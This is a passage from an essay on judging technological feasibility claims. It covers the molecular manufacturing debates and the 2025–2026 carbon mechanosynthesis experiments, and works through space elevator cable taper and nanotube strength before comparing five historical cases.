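Smalley concluded more than his argument supported. He wrote that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed that Drexler implicitly agreed "that the idea cannot work". Drexler had not agreed to this, and a missing strategy is strong evidence of impossibility only if someone would probably have found one had the machine been possible. Suppose an observer in 2003 gave molecular manufacturing an even chance of being feasible. If researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding a working strategy by then if it were feasible, the lack of one should lower the observer's estimate to about 17 per cent. If that chance was only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent.

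The lower figure seems more realistic, because very few people had tried to devise such a strategy and their tools were poor. Szilard, similarly, did not know of an element that would sustain his chain reaction in 1934. Smalley could have claimed more safely that Drexler had not yet shown the machine to be feasible.

Drexler made a similar mistake in the other direction when he wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". A decade without a refutation is good evidence if many experts have looked for flaws. But Jones observed in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* (Soft Machines, December 2004) that most scientists found Drexler's proposals too futuristic and too short of practical detail to be worth criticising. Drexler's followers then took the lack of detailed criticism as a sign that the whole programme was feasible.

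Both men also cared about the answer for reasons other than chemistry. Smalley, who campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme, worried that talk of dangerous replicating machines would turn the public against it. Drexler thought that false assurances that the technology was impossible would leave the United States unprepared for it, despite its great military importance. These motives may help to explain why neither man conceded much, though they do not make either argument wrong.

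### Moriarty and Phoenix

Jones was introducing a more technical exchange of letters between Philip Moriarty and Chris Phoenix. Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moved single molecules with scanning probe microscopes. Phoenix was at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that expected molecular manufacturing to arrive soon. Soft Machines published the letters, 56 pages in all, in January 2005.

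Moriarty began with a plan by Robert Freitas because it was detailed enough to attempt in a laboratory. Freitas proposed growing diamond from a gas onto a tool molecule to form a handle, shaped like an inverted pyramid with the molecule at its point. Moriarty objected that experimenters had grown diamond crystals from seed molecules, but never in that shape. Phoenix pointed to a second method in the plan, in which a broken microscope tip would bond to the molecule and pluck it off a surface. Freitas had warned that this method would give poor control over the molecule's position and orientation. Jones concluded that the plan would probably fail in its original form, but praised Freitas for making it concrete enough to criticise.

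Their larger dispute was about surfaces. Cutting a crystal leaves the atoms at the cut with fewer neighbours and with unused bonds, called dangling bonds. On most materials these atoms shift and pair up in new patterns, a process called reconstruction, so the actual surface differs from the one in the design. Phoenix suggested choosing another surface. Moriarty replied that very few surfaces avoid reconstruction. Mechanosynthesis also needs atoms that stay in place and bonds that point in definite directions, and each requirement shortens the list of usable materials. A designer can replace one reaction with another as long as plenty remain, but Drexler had not shown how many there were.

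Advocates had a good answer to the worry that small positioning errors would build up. As two atoms bond, they snap into a fixed arrangement, so a slightly inaccurate machine can still make an exact product. Jones replied on Soft Machines that this works only for solids with strong, directional bonds, such as diamond and silicon, and not for metals or salts.

Moriarty also returned to the fat fingers objection with a more careful version. One reaction in *Nanosystems* needs two tools to meet at the same carbon atom at right angles. Moriarty argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way. Hal Finney, who took part in the discussion, objected that Drexler had designed this reaction for a mature technology with better tips, and that Moriarty was judging it by the tips of 2005. Finney's objection is fair if the question is whether physics permits the reaction,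 but Moriarty's criticism matters more for working out how to begin developing the technology.

By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the first steps than Drexler and Smalley had. Moriarty expected experimenters to manage a limited number of steps on hydrogen-covered diamond or silicon. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, called computer-controlled chemistry with single molecules "demonstrably valid" as a concept but said that *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry. On the other side, Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, conceded in the institute's *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues* that the first systems would be "very constrained" in their materials. But Moriarty rejected the promise in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could build almost anything that natural law allows.

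Phoenix and Moriarty also disagreed about dates. According to a reader of the blog, Phoenix's group had said that diamond factories could exist by 2010 and would exist by 2025. Moriarty doubted that, within five years, anyone would even remove a hydrogen atom, add carbon and repeat the cycle several times. Nobody did so in that time, and no diamond factory existed in 2025.

### A verdict from the National Research Council

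Drexler's letters had asked for an independent scientific review. Two days after the C&EN issue, a new US law required a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices. Self-assembly means molecules arrange themselves, as they do when ice forms, so the study was not quite about Drexler's question. The National Research Council's committee found self-assembly feasible and then chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well.

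The committee accepted that Drexler's technical arguments used established science. It compared them with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets and with studies of space elevators. But it found the claims hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. A model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such factories' range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could do experiments linked to the theoretical models and the long-term goal.

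The committee was more willing to extrapolate for the machines that print computer chips. The newest chip factories could then routinely make wires as narrow as 90 nanometres. The committee calculated that if the minimum width in large-scale production kept halving every five years, manufacturers would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years. It warned that many things could break this trend. Molecular manufacturing, however, had no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

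The committee was much more definite about funding than about whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. In its view, anyone who wanted public money had to propose an experiment, however good the calculations were. It did not endorse the claim about molecular manufacturing, but its comparison with Tsiolkovsky would be odd if it had meant to rule it out. It said that making large objects cheaply would depend on efficiency, but it declined to predict the efficiency, which leaves the feasibility of that kind of manufacturing undecided.

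This was a reasonable rule for a research agency, since small experiments cost little and would be informative whatever their results. It was less useful to people deciding whether to prepare for the technology, because a lack of experimental results is weak evidence about the technology when few people are running experiments. Moriarty had noted in 2005 that no experimental programme was devoted to basic mechanosynthesis. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) reports that the small group writing papers on building diamond this way published its last one in 2011. When Open Philanthropy (2014) interviewed Moriarty, most work with scanning probes still involved sliding atoms and molecules across surfaces, and very little of it joined them together.

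### Carbon pairs on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, ran experiments of the kind the committee wanted. The company began with an old problem with the scanning tunnelling microscope. This instrument moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current between them, and it can also push or remove atoms. The experimenter rarely knows exactly which atoms are at the needle's tip, so the same push may give different results on different days.

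Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, replaced the microscope's needle with a flat-topped silicon chip and scattered tall molecules over the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip, which is also where the building takes place. Because chemists make the molecules in bulk to a known design, the experimenter knows which atoms are on both sides. Each molecule stands on three legs and has a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped by an iodine atom. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves a highly reactive end.

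The researchers first tested the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, which Moriarty had listed in 2005 as not yet done. They covered the chip with hydrogen, lined up a molecule with one hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and moved the two together. The molecule removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. According to their calculations, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer when the surfaces are far apart, and it vanishes when they are close enough. Motion alone could therefore drive the reaction at temperatures too low for heat to do so.

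In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero. Their procedure had these steps:

1. Use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two dangling bonds.
2. Remove the iodine cap from a molecule and line the molecule up with the gap.
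3. Set the voltage to zero, bring the surfaces together and draw them apart, going 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt.
4. Take an image after each attempt, and stop when the picture changes.
5. Move to a fresh molecule, check the result and repeat.

They drew an X from nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all. They also added pairs to carbon already in place, building two chains of four atoms side by side. The table gives the results for the four additions in that sequence.

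| Carbon pair added | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second pair, beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Third pair, extending one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Fourth pair, extending the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the rates are independent, the whole sequence succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. The last addition may be harder because the finished chain next to it can react too. Cowie and colleagues repeatedly saw the same unwanted product at this step and suspect that the new carbon sometimes bonds to that chain. Part of the lower rate could also be due to chance, since there were only 32 attempts.

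One result supports the committee's insistence on experiments. When the molecule pulls away, either its own bond to the carbon or the new bond between carbon and silicon has to break. The calculated strengths were almost equal, at 5.200 electronvolts for the molecule's bond and 5.139 for the new one. From those numbers alone, a designer might have expected the carbon to stay on the molecule at least half the time, but in the experiment it nearly always moved to the chip.

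A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the surface and the tool. On bare silicon, the same molecule deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. The team then replaced the molecule's one germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. This is the procedure Drexler had described to Smalley, in which the designer changes the conditions when the product is wrong. The results also agree with Moriarty, who had named hydrogen-covered silicon as one of two surfaces where a few steps should work.

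Identifying the products still requires interpretation, because the microscope shows patterns of current and doesn't identify the atoms. Cowie and colleagues matched their images to simulations and ruled out other structures. CBN treats its data as intellectual property but considers requests from academics. If an outside group found the same products using a different method, that would independently confirm these results, as the British laser measurements did for T-3.

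### A hundred steps without a mistake

A useful machine would need far more than four steps. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

0.93¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07 per cent, one build in 1,400. Using the exact count of 184 in 197 raises this to 0.11 per cent, and the confidence interval for the first step allows anything from about 0.001 to 1.7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of a perfect 100-step build, each step could fail only about once in a thousand times.

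*Nanosystems* assumes much lower error rates. The simplest assembler has about 20 million atoms. If placing each atom takes one operation and the error rate is 10⁻⁸, about 82 per cent of assemblers would have no errors. CBN's failure rate of 7 per cent is 7 million times higher than that error rate, and 70 trillion times higher than the 10⁻¹⁵ that Drexler calculated for a mature machine.

Some of this gap may close easily, since CBN's instrument is an early laboratory device and its operators can see each mistake. Blue and colleagues, for example, removed a stray silicon atom after one error. Sorting the pieces would also help. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, nearly half of all ten-step pieces come out right. A builder who could discard the bad pieces and join ten good ones would waste about half the work instead of almost all of it, although nobody has shown that joining such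 pieces works.

But the failures that CBN recorded have little to do with the wobble that the stiffness in Drexler's designs was meant to control. At 4 K, heat shakes a tool only about a ninth as far as it does at room temperature. In 9 of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from nearby instead of delivering carbon, perhaps because the molecule bent or because the hydrogen tunnelled across. Another 11 attempts failed in ways that Cowie and colleagues could not explain. Stiffer arms might prevent some of these errors. A calculated error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would apply only if every other cause of failure were eliminated, and researchers have to find those causes in the laboratory.

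Even after 163 successes in 163 attempts at removing silicon, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 300 million attempts without a failure, or some 570 years at one attempt a minute. A machine running at the million operations a second that Drexler proposed could do this in five minutes, but building that machine would itself settle most of the argument.

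The experiments weaken three of Smalley's claims by showing that simple mechanical motion can produce a chosen reaction, that it can do so much more often than not, and that it needs neither an enzyme nor a liquid. His claim about the short list still stands for now. CBN has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add carbon to silicon and add carbon to carbon, all with closely related tools on one crystal. Each tool works only once, and chemists make it by ordinary methods. The company has not reported a solid three-dimensional object, a moving part, a tool that another tool built, or carbon placement at room temperature, let alone a factory that copies itself. Open Philanthropy lists Drexler among those who expect faster progress from soft, protein-like molecules than from scanning probes, so CBN succeeded by a route that he did not consider the most promising.

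### When "if" becomes "then"

People were discussing the ethics of molecular factories long before anyone had placed a carbon pair. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to a common form of argument about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A writer says that a technology would have serious consequences if it became possible, then drops the "if" and treats those consequences as something people must deal with now. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that directing it at remote possibilities leaves less for technologies that already affect people.

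In his second letter to Smalley, Drexler wrote that the abilities molecular manufacturing brings "will be so powerful" that failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. That follows only if somebody can build molecular factories, which was the point in dispute. Smalley's side similarly treated the public's fear of replicating robots as a reason to declare them impossible.

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, scientists would get no ethical guidance about where their research was heading, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She thought ethicists should choose their subjects by what is most valuable, not just by what is current or most likely. A small chance of a very large harm can deserve more attention than a certain but minor harm.

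Roache is right that an unlikely event can be worth studying, but her rule works only if people say that the event may not happen and estimate its probability. Suppose an ethicist gives molecular factories a 2 per cent chance of arriving this century, and a 10 per cent chance of starting a major war if they do. The risk of such a war is then 0.2 per cent, which may well justify a few people spending their careers on it. A writer who begins with "when the factories arrive" has raised that risk to 10 per cent without any new evidence. CBN's results give the ethicist some reason to reconsider the 2 per cent, but no reason to change the 10 per cent.

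## Space elevators: feasible if a material can be made

The National Research Council likened Drexler's calculations to studies of space elevators, but the doubts about an elevator are easier to identify. Nobody knows how many of Drexler's reactions would work, whereas engineers largely agree on the mechanics of an elevator and on the need for a cable material many times stronger for its weight than any they can buy. Advocates therefore claim that an elevator would work if someone could supply a material with stated properties.

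### A cable that hangs from orbit

The Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov proposed the elevator in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in July 1960. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over one spot. Artsutanov suggested lowering a cable from this height, called geostationary orbit, and extending more cable outwards to balance it. Gravity pulls the cable down more strongly than the Earth's rotation throws it outwards below the orbit, while the effect of rotation is stronger above it. The two parts pull against each other, so the cable hangs in tension instead of standing like a tower. In *The space elevator*, a lecture given at Heidelberg, Bailer-Jones (2024) calculates that the cable would have to be 144,000 kilometres long, although a heavy counterweight at the top allows a shorter one.

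The American engineer Jerome Pearson published the mechanics of a space elevator in 1975. Every part of the cable below geostationary orbit has to hold up the cable beneath it, so the tension is greatest at that orbit. Pearson designed the cable to be thickest there and thinner towards both ends, so that the stress is the same everywhere.

The required thickness follows from the weight of a thin slice of cable. Suppose the slice is at a distance r from the Earth's centre and has cross-section A, density ρ and thickness dr. Its mass is ρA dr, and each kilogram of it weighs

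g(r) = GM/r² − ω²r,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and ω its rate of rotation. The cable above the slice has to pull harder than the cable below by the weight of the slice. The pull is the stress σ times the area, so

σ dA = ρA g(r) dr.

Dividing by σA and adding up all the slices from the ground, at radius R, to geostationary orbit, at radius r_G, gives

A_G/A₀ = exp(ρΔΦ/σ),

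where ΔΦ = GM(1/R − 1/r_G) − ½ω²(r_G² − R²) ≈ 4.84 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram.

The taper is the ratio of the cable's thickest cross-section to its cross-section at the ground. The table uses densities and strengths for steel and Kevlar, an aramid fibre, from Pugno's *On the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable*. It also includes two possible strengths for carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick.

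| Material | Density (kg/m³) | Strength (GPa) | Taper at full strength | Taper with a safety factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steel | 7,900 | 5 | 1.6 × 10³³ | 2.6 × 10⁶⁶ |
| Kevlar | 1,440 | 3.6 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Nanotubes | 1,300 | 50 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Nanotubes | 1,300 | 130 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

A steel cable with a cross-section of one square millimetre at the ground would have to be about five times as wide as Neptune's orbit at geostationary height. Arthur C. Clarke made the same point in a lecture preserved as SpaceRef's *The Space Elevator*. He said that people could build the elevator of chewing gum with enough taper, though it would probably need more mass than the universe contains.

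Engineers load a cable to only a fraction of its breaking strength. A safety factor of 2 means using half the strength, which doubles the exponent and so squares the taper. A cable 100,000 kilometres long that holds 5 tonnes at its lower end and breaks at 50 GPa would weigh nearly 400 tonnes if loaded to that limit, but about 2,300 tonnes with a safety factor of 2. A Kevlar cable would weigh more than 150 billion tonnes even without a safety factor. So two people who agree on all the mechanics can disagree about whether an elevator is practical because they disagree about one property of one material.

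### Edwards's ribbon

Until the 1990s, no known material came close to being strong enough for a space elevator. Aravind (2007), in *The physics of the space elevator*, dates serious scientific interest in the idea to the discovery of carbon nanotubes. Sumio Iijima described them in 1991, and in 2000 experimenters measured tensile strengths of up to 63 GPa. Their theoretical ideal strength was about 100 GPa.

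The physicist Bradley Edwards then designed an elevator in detail, with $570,000 in grants from NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts. According to The Space Review's *The space elevator*, rockets would carry up the parts of an 80-ton spacecraft, which would climb slowly to geostationary orbit and unspool a first ribbon about 20 centimetres wide. Climbers would then add material to strengthen the ribbon. In a paper reposted as *the space elevator new tool for space* (2015), Edwards estimated that construction would cost $10 billion and take 15 years. The elevator would lift about 1,000 tons a year for $250 a kilogram, when rockets cost at least $10,000.

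Edwards acknowledged that the elevator's feasibility depended on the material. He called the ribbon "the major hurdle", and at a meeting covered by The Space Review he called the material "the long pole", meaning the part that would take longest. The design needed fibres with a strength of about 100 GPa. The composites of the time contained only a few per cent nanotubes and were roughly as strong as steel, so they needed to become at least 20 times stronger.

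Predictions of a date tended to leave out the condition that the material could be made. Discover's *Going Up* reported that a full-sized ribbon could be in place "in as little as 15 years". David Smitherman, who had organised a NASA workshop on the subject, told Scientific American that elevators were still some 50 years away. Edwards and Smitherman both thought an elevator was feasible if the material could be made, but neither could calculate from that claim how long chemists would need. Edwards's 15 years had passed by 2018, and no ribbon was in place.

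### Defects in a long cable

Nicola Pugno, a structural engineer in Turin, argued in 2006 that Edwards's cable would break because a cable that large is bound to have defects. Edwards had assumed the theoretical strength of a perfect nanotube. Pugno compared the cable to glass, which can be extremely strong as a fine whisker. Nobody has made a large glass cable with the same strength, because larger pieces contain more and worse flaws.

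Pugno calculated that a single missing atom lowers a nanotube's strength to about 71 per cent of the ideal, and a large hole to about 30 per cent. Binding the tubes tightly together reduces the effect of each missing atom, but it also reduces the ideal strength by about two thirds. Either way, he expected the cable to lose at least 70 per cent of its theoretical strength, leaving about 30 GPa. The taper then rises from 1.9 to 8, or to 66 with a safety factor of 2.

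The loss is hard to estimate more exactly because no test comes near the size of the cable. Pugno applied a standard formula to data from the first metre-long nanotube ropes. In the formula, strength falls as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of nanotubes and m comes from experiments. Fitting m to the way the ropes' strength changed with the number of layers gave 118, which implied a cable strength of 22 GPa. Fitting it to the difference in strength between a microscopic tube and a metre of rope gave 2.7, which for 10²³ nanotubes implies about 100 pascals, or practically nothing. Pugno thought the second result too pessimistic because the ropes were early and crude, but the experiments were not enough to determine which value of m would hold over 100,000 kilometres.

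A year later, in *Space elevator*, Pugno (2007) derived a limit on the cable's strength without using any fitted numbers. Heat always knocks some atoms out of place while nanotubes form. In a 5,000-kilogram cable, he expected between about 10¹² and 10²⁰ missing atoms. By chance, a few would be next to each other and form cracks, the largest of them two to four atoms long. A four-atom crack leaves 1/√5, or 45 per cent, of the ideal strength, which gives a maximum of about 45 GPa.

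This ceiling assumes that the worst crack limits the strength of the whole cable. But in a loosely bound cable, one tube can break without breaking its neighbours, as Pugno himself had pointed out in 2006. His argument also doesn't show that a space elevator is impossible. At 45 GPa the taper is still only 4 or 5, which would make the cable heavier but not absurd. At 10 GPa, a strength already measured in individual tubes, it is about 540 (Pugno's rounding gives 613). He refuted the claim that Edwards's design would hold, but left open whether a thicker cable might. His answer to whether the elevator was out of order was "at present, yes; but never say never".

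### Prizes for stronger tethers

From 2005, NASA offered prizes for two of the technologies an elevator needs. SpaceNews reported that teams in the first tether contest had to beat a tether of the best commercial material by 50 per cent to win $50,000. The strongest entry fell just short. FlightGlobal reported that at a later contest in Las Cruces, the commercial tether broke the test rig and no team won. NASA's *Challenge Winners* lists the Strong Tether challenge, which closed in 2011, among the five that nobody ever won.

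The target was modest compared with what an elevator requires. A fibre 50 per cent stronger than Kevlar would reduce the taper from 260 million to about 400,000, which is still far too large to be useful. But the contests were weak evidence against an elevator, because small teams with a few months and little money were unlikely to outdo the fibre industry even if a better fibre was possible. They were better evidence that the material would not arrive quickly.

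The companion contest, for climbers powered from the ground, did have a winner, the company LaserMotive, in November 2009. Its win partially demonstrated a component that nobody had considered the main obstacle, so it should have raised confidence in the elevator only slightly.

### Seven nanotubes and a gap of 1.5 millimetres

In 2018 Bai, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported much stronger bundles in *Carbon nanotube bundles with tensile strength over 80 GPa*. They grew nearly flawless nanotubes several centimetres long, laid them across a narrow slit, and pushed on the middle of the suspended part with a probe until it broke. In an ordinary bundle some tubes are tauter than others and break first, so the researchers tightened and relaxed the bundles until the tubes shared the load more evenly.

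| Nanotubes in the sample | Strength before treatment (GPa) | Strength after treatment (GPa) | After treatment, counting the hollow cores (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 107 | 75 |
| 3 | 82 | 99 | 75 |
| 7 | 70 | 88 | 48 |

The last column matters most for an elevator. Stress is force divided by area, and the headline figures count only the area of the carbon walls, whereas the usual density of 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre includes the hollow cores. Combining that density with 88 GPa gives a taper of 2.0, while the matching figure of 48 GPa, which also includes the cores, gives 3.7. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) used the whole cross-section and reported about 43 GPa.

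Even so, this is the kind of strength an elevator needs, and the result shows that several nanotubes can share a load this well. But it is only weak evidence of how strong a cable would be. The suspended part of each bundle was about 1.5 millimetres long, and the cable would be some 67 billion times longer. The cable would also have roughly 250 billion nanotubes side by side in each square millimetre, and the samples became weaker as the number of tubes rose from two to seven.

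Tests on short samples can also miss flaws that would ruin a long cable. Suppose a nanotube has one serious flaw per metre on average. More than 99.8 per cent of samples 1.5 millimetres long would have none, but a tube running the length of the elevator would have about 100 million. In practice, manufacturers would have to join short tubes. Bai and colleagues note that nanotubes slide past each other easily, which is a major obstacle to making large fibres from them.

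Other work from those years shows the same gap between samples and products. *Building the Space Elevator* (2018) gives 25 to 31 GPa for some of the strongest nanotube composites. A cable with that strength, the density of nanotubes and no safety factor would need a taper of 8 to 12. The paper also suggests that a cable could be loaded closer to its breaking point if robots kept repairing it, as the body repairs its tissues. *The Spaceline* (2019) judged nanotubes "many years" from mass production, and Bailer-Jones told students in 2024 that they "don't yet exist in bulk".

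Some advocates now prefer flat materials. Wright (2023), in a paper on how climbers would grip the cable, lists single-crystal graphene (a flawless sheet of carbon one atom thick) and hexagonal boron nitride as candidates. Graphene has no hollow core, so stacked sheets are as dense as graphite, about 2,270 kilograms per cubic metre. At 50 GPa they would need a taper of 9, compared with 3.5 for nanotubes. At 130 GPa they would need a taper of 2.3. Theorists can still work without choosing a material, and *Exponential Tethers for Accelerated Space Elevator Deployment* (2024) does so by fixing the density at 1,300 kilograms per cubic metre and running its calculations for a range of strengths.

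### What the taper formula leaves out

The formula describes a motionless cable in empty space. A real cable would cross the paths of satellites, since everything in a lower orbit eventually passes over the equator. Pugno, using Edwards's figures, expected one of about 8,000 tracked objects to hit the cable every 250 days unless operators moved it out of the way. There are far more satellites now. Smaller debris would punch holes in the cable, and oxygen atoms in the upper atmosphere would erode it unless it had a protective coating.

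The cable would also vibrate like a guitar string, and the regular pull of the Moon and Sun could make the swings grow if it matched the cable's own rhythm. In the simple model that Pugno took from Edwards, a cable 100,000 kilometres long under a stress of 63 GPa takes about 8 hours to swing back and forth. At 30 GPa it takes 11.6 hours, close to the 12-hour rhythm of the Sun's pull. A designer who accepts a weaker material may therefore have to change the cable's length or counterweight as well as its thickness.

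According to Bailer-Jones, a 10-tonne climber would need 10 megawatts to move at 100 metres a second near the ground, more than an onboard engine could supply, and would take about four days to reach geostationary orbit at that speed. Ground-based lasers might supply that power, but LaserMotive won its prize with a far smaller machine.

Cost is even harder to infer from the mechanics. Smitherman's workshop estimated $1.50 per kilogram, and Edwards estimated $250. Lifting a kilogram takes ΔΦ, or 13.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1.34 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The lower estimate therefore leaves only 16 cents for wasted power, repairs, insurance and repaying the builders.

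Edwards considered these hazards and found none that would stop the project. He may be right, but the elevator's feasibility depends on handling them as well as on making a strong enough ribbon.

### How much the condition hides

The claim that a space elevator is feasible if someone makes the material is useful because Pearson's condition sets a numerical requirement that laboratories can test materials against. That requirement rules out steel and Kevlar, identifies the experiments worth doing, and allowed Pugno to challenge the design without disputing its mechanics. Without it, the claim would mean little, since almost any machine is feasible if its designer can assume away the hard part. Critics cannot test a claim that elevators will come "with advances in materials," because it does not specify what the material must do.

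Nordmann complained that writers on nanotechnology drop the "if", and doing so can also create a false disagreement. Suppose an advocate gives the elevator an 80 per cent chance of working with a suitable fibre, and a sceptic gives it a 4 per cent chance overall. They may agree completely if both see a 5 per cent chance of getting the fibre. *Space Elevator Architecture and Roadmaps*, from the International Space Elevator Consortium (ISEC), a group of advocates, describes three designs, including Edwards's, as "validated". Nobody has built any of them, so the word can mean only that the designs passed checks on paper.

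A condition can also leave out too much. The elevator needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of fibre that keeps a strength of 50 GPa over 100,000 kilometres, through every joint, for years, under bombardment. Shortening this to "a material of 50 GPa" makes it sound as if the bundles of 2018 had almost met the condition, when they came close on strength but provided almost no evidence about the other requirements.

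Some designers have tried to remove the need for a new material. ISEC's *Design Considerations for the Multi-stage Space Elevator* (2018) proposes active supports, built up from the ground, to carry the lowest parts of the cable, where gravity is strongest. According to the paper, carbon-fibre yarn already on the market would be strong enough for a design with five stages, but the supports would be enormous and of a kind that nobody has built. *The Spaceline* instead proposes hanging a cable from the Moon towards the Earth, for which Kevlar is strong enough. The cable's lower end would stay far above the ground, so travellers would still need a rocket to reach it.

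## What the five cases show about standards of evidence

Engineers know exactly what a space elevator lacks, but not whether anyone will ever make it. The other four debates involved different kinds of doubt, and different kinds of evidence reduced them.

| Claim | Best evidence before a device existed | Strongest objection | What moved informed opinion | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
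| An engine can carry a person through the air | Manned gliders, with measurements of lift and engine power | Larger copies of a machine need more power per pound | Eyewitness reports in 1906, public flights in 1908 | Flew in 1903 |
| A few kilograms of uranium-235 can destroy a city | A critical-mass formula and partial measurements | Nobody had pure uranium-235 to test | British and American reviews in 1941 | Worked in 1945 |
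| A fusion plant can produce useful power | The Sun, hydrogen bombs and Lawson's condition | Plasma loses heat too fast | Laser measurements in 1969, gains above 1 from 2022 | Net gain with lasers, no power plant |
| Machines can build large products molecule by molecule | Ribosomes and the calculations in *Nanosystems* | Too few reactions would work reliably | Little until the experiments of 2025 and 2026 | Four additions in a row, no factory |
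| A cable can carry climbers to orbit | Pearson's mechanics and tests on single nanotubes | A long cable is bound to have flaws | The discovery of nanotubes, then Pugno's work on defects | Strong bundles 1.5 millimetres long, no cable |

Only the flight and bomb cases have been settled. The other three can test a standard of evidence only through narrower claims whose deadlines have passed, such as ignition by 2012, a diamond factory by 2025 or an elevator ribbon by 2018.

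### Working devices and eminent experts

People who believe in a machine only after it has worked will never accept a false claim of feasibility, and they would have been right to doubt all three of those dates. But they would also have rejected the bomb project in 1941, when nobody could have shown them a bomb, and the first one they saw might have been an enemy's. Even a working device may not convince people who have not seen it, as the Wrights found. Waiting for a device suits a buyer, who loses little by the delay, better than a government that has to prepare for what others may build.

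Eminent experts usually disagreed, so trusting them gave no clear answer. Newcomb thought he had shown the aeroplane was impossible, while Langley and Chanute thought it was close. Rutherford dismissed atomic power eight years before James Chadwick gave the bomb a 99 per cent chance. Cockcroft was 90 per cent confident that ZETA's neutrons came from fusion, but Spitzer pointed out that the results did not fit the theory. Smalley called self-replicating nanobots impossible, but the National Research Council reported in 2006 that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could eventually do.

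The experts who were right had usually looked at measurements of the quantity in dispute. Newcomb offered no figures for engines, and Cockcroft had counted neutrons without knowing how their energies varied with direction. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight, and measurement doesn't guarantee success, since Langley measured lift carefully and his full-size machine still fell into the river. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) studied a much larger set of American predictions and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field.

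### Calculations and partial demonstrations

Calculation from known laws worked best for finding how much of something a machine needs. Lawson's condition and the taper formula have held up, and they ruled out cold plasmas and steel cables before anyone wasted money on them. Calculations did worse when they had to include everything that might happen. The designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction in lithium-7, and Nuckolls's model of laser fusion left out bumps on the fuel capsule. Newcomb, who also calculated from known laws, left out the effect of speed on lift. Enthusiasts and sceptics alike omitted something important, and checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

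The strength of the evidence depends on how large an error would overturn the conclusion. The case for the bomb held even though the estimate of the critical mass was badly wrong, but SPARC's predicted gain of 10 depends heavily on the confinement time.

A partial demonstration can be very strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on which part it demonstrates. Suppose a machine needs four parts, whose independent chances of working are 95, 90, 90 and 10 per cent. The chance that all four work is about 8 per cent. A successful test of the 95 per cent part leaves that chance at about 8 per cent, but a successful test of the 10 per cent part raises it to about 77 per cent. The climber that won NASA's prize was like the 95 per cent part, since few people had thought climbers were the main obstacle. The Wrights' glides of 1902 demonstrated control, the problem that had defeated or killed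 their predecessors, so they were more like a test of the 10 per cent part.

Requiring a small version first would have stopped the bomb project. It also makes the elevator look easier to build than it is, because short fibres can lack the flaws of long ones.

### Figures of merit and reference classes

Of the five cases, only fusion has a figure of merit with a long history. It tracked progress well but could not predict when a power plant would be built, because that also depended on who would pay for the next machine. In the flight case, engine weight per horsepower was of little use once balance had become the main obstacle. A figure of merit is useful only if it measures what is still missing. For the elevator, that would be strength at a stated length.

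The history of a technology's performance record may predict its next advance better than a larger set of data. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether the best performance in a technology would advance in a given year. One used four measures of the record's history, and the other added twenty measures of the products on the market. In tests on the 19 years from 2005 to 2023, the extra measures made the predictions less accurate in most years and made the more confident predictions overconfident.

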